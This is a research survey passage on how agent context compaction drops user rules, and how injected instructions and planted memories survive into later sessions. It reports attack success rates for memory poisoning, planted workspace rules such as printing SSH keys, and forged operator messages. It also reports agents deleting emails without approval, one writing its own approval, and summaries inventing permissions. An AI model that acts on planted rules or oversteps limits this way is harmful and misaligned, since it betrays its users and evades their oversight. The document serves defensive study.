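Chen tested how agents behave after compaction when they have been working under a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. In each episode, the agent received the rule and worked through harmless tasks until the harness compacted the history. The user then asked for something the rule forbade. A program inspected the agent's next tool call and counted a violation if, for example, the email's recipient was outside the company. Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under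 seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. These are the violation rates in the three conditions that involved no attack or defence:

| Model | Rule never stated | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
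| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The overall rise in violations from 0% to 30% is based on 189 episodes per condition. A larger repeat with five of the models found a rise of 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 43. DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when nobody had stated it. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look normal while omitting the rule, but each model's figure comes from only 27 episodes, so the differences for these two models could be due to chance.

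A separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never violated the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but violated it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it did not. That is not far from the 47% rate for agents that never had the rule. Outside content that the agent reads can also bias the summariser towards leaving a rule out, and these counts include such episodes.

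Chen then edited the summaries to test whether the missing text caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when its context included the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and 0% of the time when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

To separate the summariser's part from the agent's, Chen had one model write the summary and another continue from it. This test used only the five company policies among the nine rules, with 15 episodes per combination:

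| Summariser | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules about half the time when another model wrote its summaries, so its good record in the first table depended on writing its own. Violation rates ranged from 9% to 60% across summarisers (averaged over agents) and from 29% to 55% across agents (averaged over summarisers). Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not is therefore a little too strong.

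The harness also affects how often agents break the rule. With LangMem, a standard memory component for agents, GLM's violation rate rose to 70%. The agent framework AutoGen has a buffer that discards the oldest messages, and with it DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 episodes. In a comparison of four compaction methods, only the one that kept both the beginning and the end of the history had no violations, presumably because the rule was at the beginning.

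Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries containing the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Even if a rule had an independent 80% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving four would be only $0.8^4$, or about 41%.

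The losses mattered most for rules that a model could not have learned in training. Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 points on average, with the largest increase, 67 points, for a rule that all emails must be in English. For four widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, the average increase was 6 points. A model that already refuses to disclose the number doesn't need the rule's text, but it does need the text to know that a particular company limits purchases to $100.

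Chen also delivered the same rules through different channels. Compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised them by 50 points for a rule in a user's message, 45 for a memory entry and 33 for a tool result. A business that deploys an agent can put rules in the system message, but someone typing into a chat usually can't.

### Length, position and wording

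Wang and colleagues directly measured how many rules survive compaction. They studied side constraints, which are user instructions about how to carry out a task, such as showing a draft before sending any email. They inserted 15 such constraints, one at a time, into long chat, tool-use and web-research histories, compacted the histories, and had a model judge whether each summary still contained the constraint. A human annotator checked a sample of 50 summaries and agreed with the model on all of them.

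On average, 17% of the constraints survived. This is an unweighted average over eight compaction methods and three types of history, and individual results ranged from 0% to 98%. The two methods that don't use a model to write a summary kept almost none of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 98% of the constraints in research histories but only 6.7% in chats. The chats are a harsh test, because Wang and colleagues stitched each one together from more than a hundred separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applies. However, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 real constraints taken from GitHub issues, in histories that had not been stitched together.

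In tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, the best combinations of model and prompt kept about 90% of the constraints placed at the start. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, kept 36% with the Pi prompt. Compacting earlier would therefore help a rule survive each compaction, but it would also mean more compactions per session. Wang and colleagues did not test which effect is larger.

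Position mattered about as much. In the same 100,000-token histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the user's last message. When the histories were half as long, it kept 59%, 70% and 81%. The gains were largest for the constraints that moved the most towards the summary request, which comes at the end. This suggests that a summariser is more likely to keep text near that request. It also helps to explain why repeated compaction is so damaging, since a rule that survives in one summary will be among the oldest text when the next compaction starts.

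Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive compaction. In one combination of model and prompt, calling a constraint important raised retention from 24% to 38%. Saying that it applied for the rest of the session had a similar effect, but doing both helped little more. Repeating a constraint helped up to about 30 repetitions, with most of the benefit in the first ten. Constraints on how the agent should work, such as always searching the web before answering, survived least often.

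Wang and colleagues also checked whether a model followed the constraints. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b complied with six of them in tool-use histories, first when it had to choose between two answers and then when it could write freely and call tools:

| Condition | Choice of two answers | Free use of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint in the history | 43% | 28% |
| Constraint in the full history | 66% | 73% |
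| Constraint given before compaction | 49% | 32% |
| Constraint added after compaction | 97% | 99.7% |

Compaction removed most of the constraint's effect in both tests. But compliance was already far below its maximum when the full history was still in context, which is consistent with the fading that occurs in long contexts without compaction.

### Why retention and obedience can come apart

Wang and colleagues tested the consequences in a realistic task, modelled on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to review an inbox of 460 messages and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then wrote messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

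No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The violation rate was 37% (28 of 75) when the summary omitted the constraint and 8% (2 of 25) when the summary kept it. The 37% is close to Chen's 38%, but the tasks were so different that the match is partly luck. The evidence is also weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued five times with a different message.

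Agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions even though the user's first message after compaction restated the constraint. Chen found no violations in 90 episodes where the rule survived. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The most important difference is probably the number of opportunities to break the rule. Chen's agent made a single tool call after the forbidden request, whereas the inbox agent worked through hundreds of emails, and a single deletion at any point made the session a failure. Suppose an agent has a 0.28% chance of breaking a restated rule at each step. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.9972^{50}$, or about 13%. In 90 tests of one step each, the expected number of violations is only 0.25, so finding none would be unsurprising. Chen's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about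 3% per test.

The restated rule also appeared alongside the original summary, which could conflict with it. In one published example, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails. In Chen's episodes, the rule remained in the summary itself. The wording may also have mattered. A ban on external email has no exceptions, but "don't act until I tell you to" ends when the user gives permission, and an agent can mistake something else for permission. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

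An agent can also lose a rule without breaking it, because the loss does harm only if the agent would otherwise do what the rule forbids. Santos-Grueiro tested five models in 90 runs, including some in which the rule was missing or damaged, and no model proposed a forbidden action. The final requests in those runs were neutral, such as finishing maintenance on a code repository, whereas Chen's users asked directly for what the rule forbade.

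### What happens to injected text

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked injected instructions through summarisation. Each instruction contained a marker, which was a unique, searchable random string. One agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report by email. The marker survived in the summary in all 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini, all 8 with DeepSeek Chat, 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini and none of 40 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

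The study most prominently reports no successful attacks in 164 runs with Claude and a 53% success rate for GPT-4o-mini. These figures cover four types of attack, some of which never pass through a newly written summary, so they don't measure how often injected content survives summarisation.

Wang interprets the Claude result as a defence that works when Claude writes the summary, and a small test supports this. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it, Haiku carried out the injected action in 2 of 3 runs. The summary's wording may also matter. GPT-4o-mini ignored the injected instruction in all three runs when it had written the summary itself, but obeyed it in all three when DeepSeek had written it. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction exactly while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it, though three runs are too few to establish this.

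Those summaries were short notes about a document, whereas a compaction summary has to record the agent's work in enough detail for the agent to continue it. In Fei and colleagues' tests of live Claude Code sessions, the summary kept an attacker's bank account number in 19 of 20 cases, presenting it as part of an instruction that the agent had declined. Summaries by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, similarly kept the attacker's account or address in 220 cases and marked it as suspicious or injected in 219 of them.

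So the text of an injection can survive compaction without keeping its effect, because a record of a refused instruction works more like a warning. To measure the warning's effect, Fei and colleagues used Progent, a program that decides which actions the agent may take based on the latest user message. After compaction, that message is the summary. Among summaries that kept the attacker's details, Progent included those details in the agent's permissions in 349 of 536 cases without a warning and 7 of 230 with one. The two groups of summaries also differed in other ways, so the researchers tested adding one warning sentence and changing nothing else. This reduced the number of cases in which Progent included the details from 92 to 58 of 150, so the warning itself helps, but by less than the raw difference between the groups.

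Planted information is harder to catch. When the attacker's account number appeared as an ordinary detail in a landlord's notice, with no instruction attached, the same models mostly kept it without a warning. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that helps to explain this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system accepts a value from a record that a legitimate source wrote, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a record that an attacker wrote. If the system sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote which part, then

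$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly, the distance is 0, and a system that accepts 90% of genuine account numbers must also accept 90% of forged ones. A better summary prompt cannot change this. Injected instructions are easier to recognise than forged account numbers because ordinary notices rarely contain commands addressed to an AI agent.

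### Rules that appear in the summary

A summary may also contain rules and permissions that nobody set. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for them in summaries written by two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, during invented office and coding tasks with no attacker. Each task had a full list of permitted and forbidden actions to check the summaries against. On the main set of new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss's contained a restriction with no basis in the record. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss's. The true rates may be higher, because the AI models that confirmed these cases were given only the summaries that a simple program had flagged.

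Chu traced 42 of the false permissions and found that 18 followed an approval that was later withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything. In one case, the summary recorded that a colleague had approved renaming something but left out that the colleague had later withdrawn the approval.

Chu then reran the same situations with the false permissions replaced by neutral text. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. This suggests that false permissions change behaviour, although Chu pooled the first set only after seeing the results. For invented restrictions, the test planned in advance found no clear effect. Replacing the system prompt's vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with an explanation of where requirements come from cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks.

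According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had, on extremely rare occasions, seen models in training write unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries.

### Whether compaction favours injected rules

No study seems to have compared how many authorised standing rules and how many injected ones survive the same compactor, though two of the experiments come close.

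In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, the user gave the landlord's account number and the attacker's notice gave a different one. The summary recorded both. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions based on the user's own messages never did. However, the test involved facts about where to send money rather than rules about how to behave.

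The other is Chen's comparison of channels, in which violations of the same rule rose less when it came from a tool result (33 points) than when the user stated it (50 points). This gives no sign that summarisers drop rules from tools more readily than rules from users. The evidence is weak because Chen measured violations, not whether the rules survived summarisation, and the rules were legitimate company policies.

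The other findings suggest that a summariser is likely to keep recent text, exact details and unfinished work. Instructions injected through web pages and files are usually more recent than the user's rules, because the agent reads them later. Claude Code's prompts ask for exact names, numbers and wording. In Fei and colleagues' tests of its default prompt, adding harmless tool results around a planted account number did not make the number less likely to survive. An injected request for a specific action, such as a payment, often contains exact details and can look like unfinished work. When the coding agent OpenHands used its standard prompt, its summaries listed the attacker's payment as pending work.

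An injected standing rule has less of an advantage. A planted instruction to favour one brand from now on is general and unrelated to the current task, like the user rules that compaction drops. Recency would help it survive the first compaction, but after that it would be in the old summary with everything else. Newer models also tend to flag injected instructions they notice, and a user's rule gives them no reason to do so. So compaction probably favours one-off injected tasks and planted facts over a user's standing rules, while injected standing rules may be about as fragile as authorised ones. Researchers could test this by placing the same sentence at the same point in a history, once in a user message and once in a tool result.

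### Keeping rules outside the summary

Asking the summariser to keep rules helps, but it still drops most of them. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. More effective remedies store the rules separately, so keeping them doesn't depend on the summariser.

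Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as an extractor that checks each user message for constraints meant to last and adds any new ones to a list. The harness attaches the list to the summary after each compaction. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds in total. The extractor did worst on the constraints whose loss can do the most damage, which are those about actions, such as a ban on sending emails. It missed about one in eight of them.

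The extractor takes constraints only from user messages, so it ignores rules on web pages but also misses legitimate ones in project files. Its list could also become outdated, because the update step adds constraints and skips duplicates. If a user bans deleting emails and later allows it, the old ban may remain on the list.

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, keeps the exact wording of each rule in a protected store. The harness puts the rules back after every compaction and checks that they are present. This reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

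Constraint Pinning works only for explicitly stated rules, and it preserves an unauthorised rule equally well if the harness mistakes it for an authorised one. It also can't establish whether a message has the authority to change the rules. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as set by the operator and impossible to override in conversation reduced violations only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes to the rules need a separate channel that text in the context can't imitate.

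For permissions, Fei and colleagues built such a channel. Their gate attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and later gives Progent only the complete, tagged sequence of messages, while the agent continues to read the summary. If a message is missing or altered, Progent permits nothing. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary, and the checks took less than half a millisecond per request. When the summary reached agents as a tool result, however, they completed 19 of the user's tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. The gate also can't protect the user who leaves a decision to a document, for example by asking the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives. OpenAI took a simpler step in the same direction in October 2026, when the program that reviews Codex's actions began treating summaries as the assistant's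 words, not the user's.

Rules in protected storage still have to fit into the context. Santos-Grueiro tested a design called ControlCapsule (SafeContext in Chen's paper), which records who set each rule and what it applies to, reserves space for the rules, and stops the agent if they don't all fit. In replays of real agent histories under artificially tight limits, rules in protected storage always survived, while rules in the ordinary history vanished or became weaker in most setups. The original histories had used at most 11% of the available space, so the replays don't show how often rules are lost or weakened in practice.

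In 48 tests, the rules themselves took up too much space. With simple pinning, the agent continued with an incomplete set of rules in 25 of them, without any warning. Adding a check that all the rules fit eliminated these silent failures, but the agent stopped in those 25 cases instead. The full ControlCapsule design was no better on this measure, stopping the agent in 31 cases, or 27 in a more compact version. The owner of a stopped agent has to shorten the rules or give them more space before it can continue.

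## How an outside instruction is stored and comes back in a later session

An instruction from a web page can outlast the session only if something writes it to persistent memory. Xie and colleagues note that, among early attacks, AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker had direct access to the agent's knowledge base, while MINJA (2025) required only ordinary interaction with the agent. Most recent tests give the attacker even less access: control over a document, page or email that the agent reads while working for someone else.

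### Who writes the memory

Many assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, have a memory tool. The model decides when to call the tool and supplies the sentence to store. If a user uploads a report and asks a question about it, the same model reads the report, answers the question and controls the tool, so a line planted in the report only has to mislead that one model to get stored.

Other systems leave the writing to a memory manager, a separate model that goes through each exchange afterwards and extracts statements worth keeping. Mem0, a popular memory component for agents, works this way. In the version that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document. A planted preference could reach the store only if the assistant repeated it in the answer and the manager then took it for a fact about the user:

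$$P(\text{written}) = P(\text{repeated}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{repeated})$$

The manager is an extra obstacle for the attacker, but it has less information than the assistant. Once the assistant's answer says that the user likes a certain brand, nothing in the manager's input shows that the claim came from a document.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory writes into four channels by what triggers them. A text may tell the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it. The system prompt may contain a general policy, such as saving whatever seems useful, which the model applies to everything it reads. The harness may condense the conversation into long-term memory when the context fills up or the session ends. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a skill, a stored procedure that they follow when a similar task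 comes up.

Dash and colleagues attribute the risk in these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a sentence came from. Another two are in the prompts, because the policies on what to save are vague and the compaction prompts do not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The remaining five concern the design of the system:

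- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the write.
- Text from all sources shares one context.
- An outsider can bring on a compaction by supplying long content.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- Agents that refine their own skills treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a planted step can become more firmly established with use.

### How often planted memories reach the store

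Pulipaka and colleagues measured write rates with 700 documents, including news articles, court decisions, code and company filings. The user asked an ordinary question about each document, which contained planted text meant to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. The false memory concerned behaviour in 500 documents, for example a brand preference, a political belief or an invented illness, and actions in the other 200, such as always uploading exported files to an outside address. A separate model judged whether the stored entry had the attacker's intended meaning.

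| Model | Behaviour, memory tool | Behaviour, manager | Action, memory tool | Action, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

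The researchers tuned the attack behind these rates in advance, using different models and documents from those tested. With a cruder attack from earlier work, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the behaviour memories through the memory tool and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none, but DeepSeek still stored 79%. The table therefore shows what a determined attacker can achieve, and is little guide to the effect of an average hostile web page.

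Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored most of the behaviour memories from the document but only 6.5% of the action memories. Its resistance depended partly on what the action memories said and partly on where they came from. When the researchers, acting as the user, asked it directly to save them, it saved 56.5%, while the other five models saved between 81% and 99.5%. Sonnet was also the only model that often told the user about the attempt. It openly refused in 61% of the action cases where it stored nothing, whereas the other models usually answered the question without telling the user that the document was hostile.

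The write rate depends on the setup as well as the model. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the document format and memory tool of Claude or Gemini, it stored far fewer planted memories. They also tested five small models as the memory manager on the same 70 documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the planted memory in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. Flash-Lite was the manager in the main test, so the rates in the table's manager columns are near the high end of what this design produces.

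Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the choice of manager matters more than the choice of assistant, but their figures support this only if Sonnet is left out. Averaged over the five managers, the rates for the six assistants range from 11% to 57%, which is wider than the range for managers. Without Sonnet, the assistants range from 29% to 57% and the managers from 28% to 73%.

The high write rates seem to conflict with Gadgil and colleagues' finding that outside content rarely gets Claude Code or Codex to overwrite their own instruction files. That finding is based on attempts during early exploration, for which they give no rate. The two kinds of storage also differ in purpose. An assistant is supposed to call its memory tool often and without much thought, while a coding agent has little reason to edit CLAUDE.md during an ordinary task and seems to treat the file as more privileged.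 Neither result shows that agents in general are easy or hard to poison.

### How a stored memory returns

The simplest design puts every stored memory into the context of every session. This guarantees retrieval, but the memories take up more of the context as the store grows.

With similarity search, an embedding model converts each memory and the user's request into lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The system ranks each memory $m$ against the request $q$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

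$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

and loads a fixed number of the closest ones. It does this even if none of them has much to do with the request, unless the developer sets a minimum score.

In a third design, a separate model reads the stored memories and picks those that would help with the request. It can pick none, unlike a similarity search that returns a fixed number of results.

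Pulipaka and colleagues tested all three with requests that were either related to the planted memory's subject or unrelated to it. For similarity search, the planted entry was one of 40 to 60 memories. These are the ranges over the six models:

| Design | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything loaded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
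| Similarity search, 15 results | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
| Similarity search, 5 results | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |
| Selection by a model | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |

Similarity search retrieved behaviour memories for unrelated requests little more often than chance. Picking 15 memories at random from a store of 40 to 60 would include the planted one 25% to 38% of the time, and picking five would include it 8% to 13% of the time. Loading fewer memories therefore protects the user with little harm to related requests.

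Action memories came back almost every time, even for unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that instructions about work resemble any request for work. The other memories in the store probably contributed too, since they were mostly facts about the user's life. A planted rule about preparing documents may have been the closest match to a request about servers because nothing else in the store concerned a task. In a store full of real work instructions, more memories would compete with the planted one to match a request.

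In Xie and colleagues' tests, the agent retrieved content that had to be loaded on demand only about half the time, and 79.4% of the failures occurred because it never started a search. An agent that searched its memory more often would serve its user better, but it would also bring back more planted rules.

Agents open some on-demand files much more reliably than others, however. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule in a file that the agent had to open itself, instructing it to install an outdated, vulnerable version of a software package. Three of the four models they tested installed that version in 80% to 100% of trials, so they must have opened the file at least that often. The always-loaded instruction file included an instruction to consult it, and a programming task gave them a reason to do so.

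### Why Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw

Dash and colleagues used MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, to compare two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so any difference between them comes from the harness. In each case, the agent worked on a task that exposed it to material with planted content. The researchers checked whether the content had reached the memory store, then opened a new session and made a related request.

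The figure they call retrieval success counts a case only if the agent's response reflects the planted rule, so it combines retrieval and adoption. They measured it only on cases where the write had succeeded, so its product with the write rate, also shown in the table, covers the whole chain:

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | Acted on, if stored | Whole chain | Hermes: stored | Acted on, if stored | Whole chain |
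|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command set off by a common user reply | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Task that turns into a skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

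OpenClaw has no skill-writing channel, so the last row applies only to Hermes. Across the other five rows, the whole chain succeeded on average in about 5% of cases for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes. Hermes stored planted content twice as often as OpenClaw and acted on stored content almost four times as often.

Hermes stores more than OpenClaw because its policy on what to save is more generous. It also condenses its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters, which hostile content can easily reach. The policy matters most for content that contains no command, such as a false fact presented as a company procedure. The model has no instruction to follow, so it saves the fact only if the policy counts it as worth keeping. OpenClaw kept 8% of such facts and Hermes kept 65%.

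Hermes and OpenClaw differ more in the later session. When a session starts, Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt as a fixed snapshot, so a planted entry is there from the beginning, without any search. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes' rates for acting on stored content therefore measure only how often the model adopts content already in its prompt. If the model adopted retrieved content equally often in OpenClaw, the table would imply that OpenClaw retrieved it 14% to 51% of the time, depending on the type of content.

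That assumption may favour Hermes too much. The same sentence may influence the agent less as a search result than in the system prompt. A snapshot in the system prompt would also survive compaction in many harnesses.

The research is not entirely clear on how OpenClaw loads memory. Pulipaka and colleagues say it places all its memories in the context, perhaps because they used a different version or a different memory file. The comparison covers only one model, and in the email, Slack and web-browsing tasks, Dash and colleagues put the planted text directly into the prompt and labelled it as external. The advantage for always-loaded content is more certain than the exact ranking of the two products, because Xie and colleagues found the same advantage in a separate test.

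### Why relevance decides whether a dormant rule acts

Retrieval does not guarantee adoption. To measure adoption on its own, Pulipaka and colleagues put each planted memory in the context of a new session. Behaviour memories were tested in conversations of three to six turns, and action memories in simulated OpenClaw workspaces where the agent had files and tools. These are the shares of sessions in which the memory influenced the answer or the agent carried out, or tried to carry out, the planted action:

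| Model | Conversation, related | Conversation, unrelated | Agent task, related | Agent task, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

Each figure comes from 100 sessions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The gap between related and unrelated requests is at least 42 points for every model.

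Pulipaka and colleagues call the mechanism "contextual assimilation". A planted memory works best when it can pass for background information that helps with the request. One of their examples is a false memory that the user wants all final offer letters to omit a clause on liability for protective equipment. If the user asks for an offer letter, the model can leave out the clause and appear to do what the user wanted, so the attack can succeed without the model having to choose between the user and the attacker. If the user asks for a recipe, the memory is irrelevant and using it would look out of place.

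Relevance affects retrieval in the same way. A model selects memories by whether they would help with the request, and the model that answers then applies a similar standard. A planted memory that passes one step is therefore likely to pass the other, so the two steps protect less than two independent checks would.

For action memories and unrelated requests, the researchers did not measure adoption after a similarity search. They instead used the adoption rate from the design in which a model selects the memories, which gave an estimated 27.5% success rate for the whole chain with Gemini. But that adoption rate is based on only about a dozen memories, all of which the selecting model had returned as relevant. When all memories were in the context, which also makes retrieval certain, the whole chain succeeded in 7% of cases. The true figure for similarity search is probably much closer to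 7% than to 27.5%.

A planted rule can therefore go unused for a long time without weakening. If one session in 20 concerns offer letters, the user will open 20 sessions on average to reach one where the rule is likely to be applied, so 19 apparently normal sessions don't show that the memory is clean. A very general rule is relevant to more requests, but the results for unrelated tasks suggest that models are less likely to apply a memory with no obvious connection to the task.

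Rules that send private data to outsiders were among the hardest to get stored, but once they were in memory, every model acted on them more often than on rules for any other kind of action. Adoption ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Gemini. The models apparently scrutinize such a rule more when asked to save it than when they find it in memory, so an attacker who gets one stored may meet little resistance afterwards.

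Whether a planted brand preference affects later sessions depends heavily on its wording. Attempts to change the agent's preferences rarely succeeded in Xie and colleagues' tests, but in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, memories promoting a product influenced 41.5% of conversations on average, including the unrelated ones. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues' attacks had to replace the criteria the agent used to choose between options. When a retrieved memory had no effect in their tests, the most common reason was that the agent had kept its existing criteria. Pulipaka and colleagues instead planted statements about what the user likes, which an assistant that tries to please its user is likely to follow.

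Gadgil and colleagues confirmed that an agent may not follow an instruction even when it is in the context. They planted rules in workspace files and ran ten trials for each model. One rule told the agent that every new Python file must include code that prints the user's private SSH key, a login credential. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed this rule, although the harness always loaded the file containing it. They had to open a file to see the rule to install the outdated package, yet they followed it in 90% and 80% of trials, respectively. This shows that always-loaded text can fail where less prominent text succeeds. But the package rule also looked like an ordinary project requirement, while the key rule looked like theft. They tested each rule in only one file, so the results do not separate the effect of the file from the effect of the rule.

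Weaker models were not consistently more vulnerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%, but GPT-5.2 never installed the package because it left that command for the user to run. A rule to recommend a particular credit card succeeded in 40% of GPT-5.2's trials and 100% of GPT-5.5's. The two Claude models recommended the card in at most 10% of trials. Another file in the workspace already contained an instruction to stay neutral between brands, and the responses from both models that Gadgil and colleagues publish mention the conflict. An authorised rule on the same subject can therefore protect against a planted one, at least with some models.

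A model may notice a planted rule without removing it. In tests that ran over three sessions, Opus reported the credit-card rule to the user and did not follow it, but the rule was still in the file at the end of nine of ten trials because Opus asked for permission to delete it and no one answered. Haiku deleted the rule in four of ten trials. Opus's caution about editing the user's files left the rule in place for the next model that read them.

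### The whole chain and the checks on live products

For five of the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual planted memories from the document to the later session, with a model selecting which memories to load. For related requests, this chain succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases for behaviour memories. For action memories, it succeeded in 60% to 66% of cases, except with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it succeeded in 3%. For unrelated requests, it succeeded in at most 1% of cases for behaviour memories and 5% for action memories.

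The ranking of models changes between storage and use. With 100 behaviour memories and related requests, GPT-5.4 stored 94, had 90 returned and used 41. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 72, had 63 returned and used 52. A buyer who compared only write rates would consider Sonnet much safer, even though the attack succeeded more often against it. For action memories, the write rate is enough to compare the models, because Sonnet stored so few that the later stages made little difference.

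These tests ran in simulated assistants. The researchers reconstructed the system prompts and memory tools of commercial products, partly from leaked copies, so they also checked attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 stored it in 22 of 25.

The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the simulation, which is why Sonnet can score 96% here and 6.5% on action memories in the main test. The checks show that success in the simulation predicts success on the real products well, but they do not measure how often a new attack would succeed. The reported successes also concern only storage, so they are not evidence about later sessions on those websites.

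### Defences when the agent reads the document

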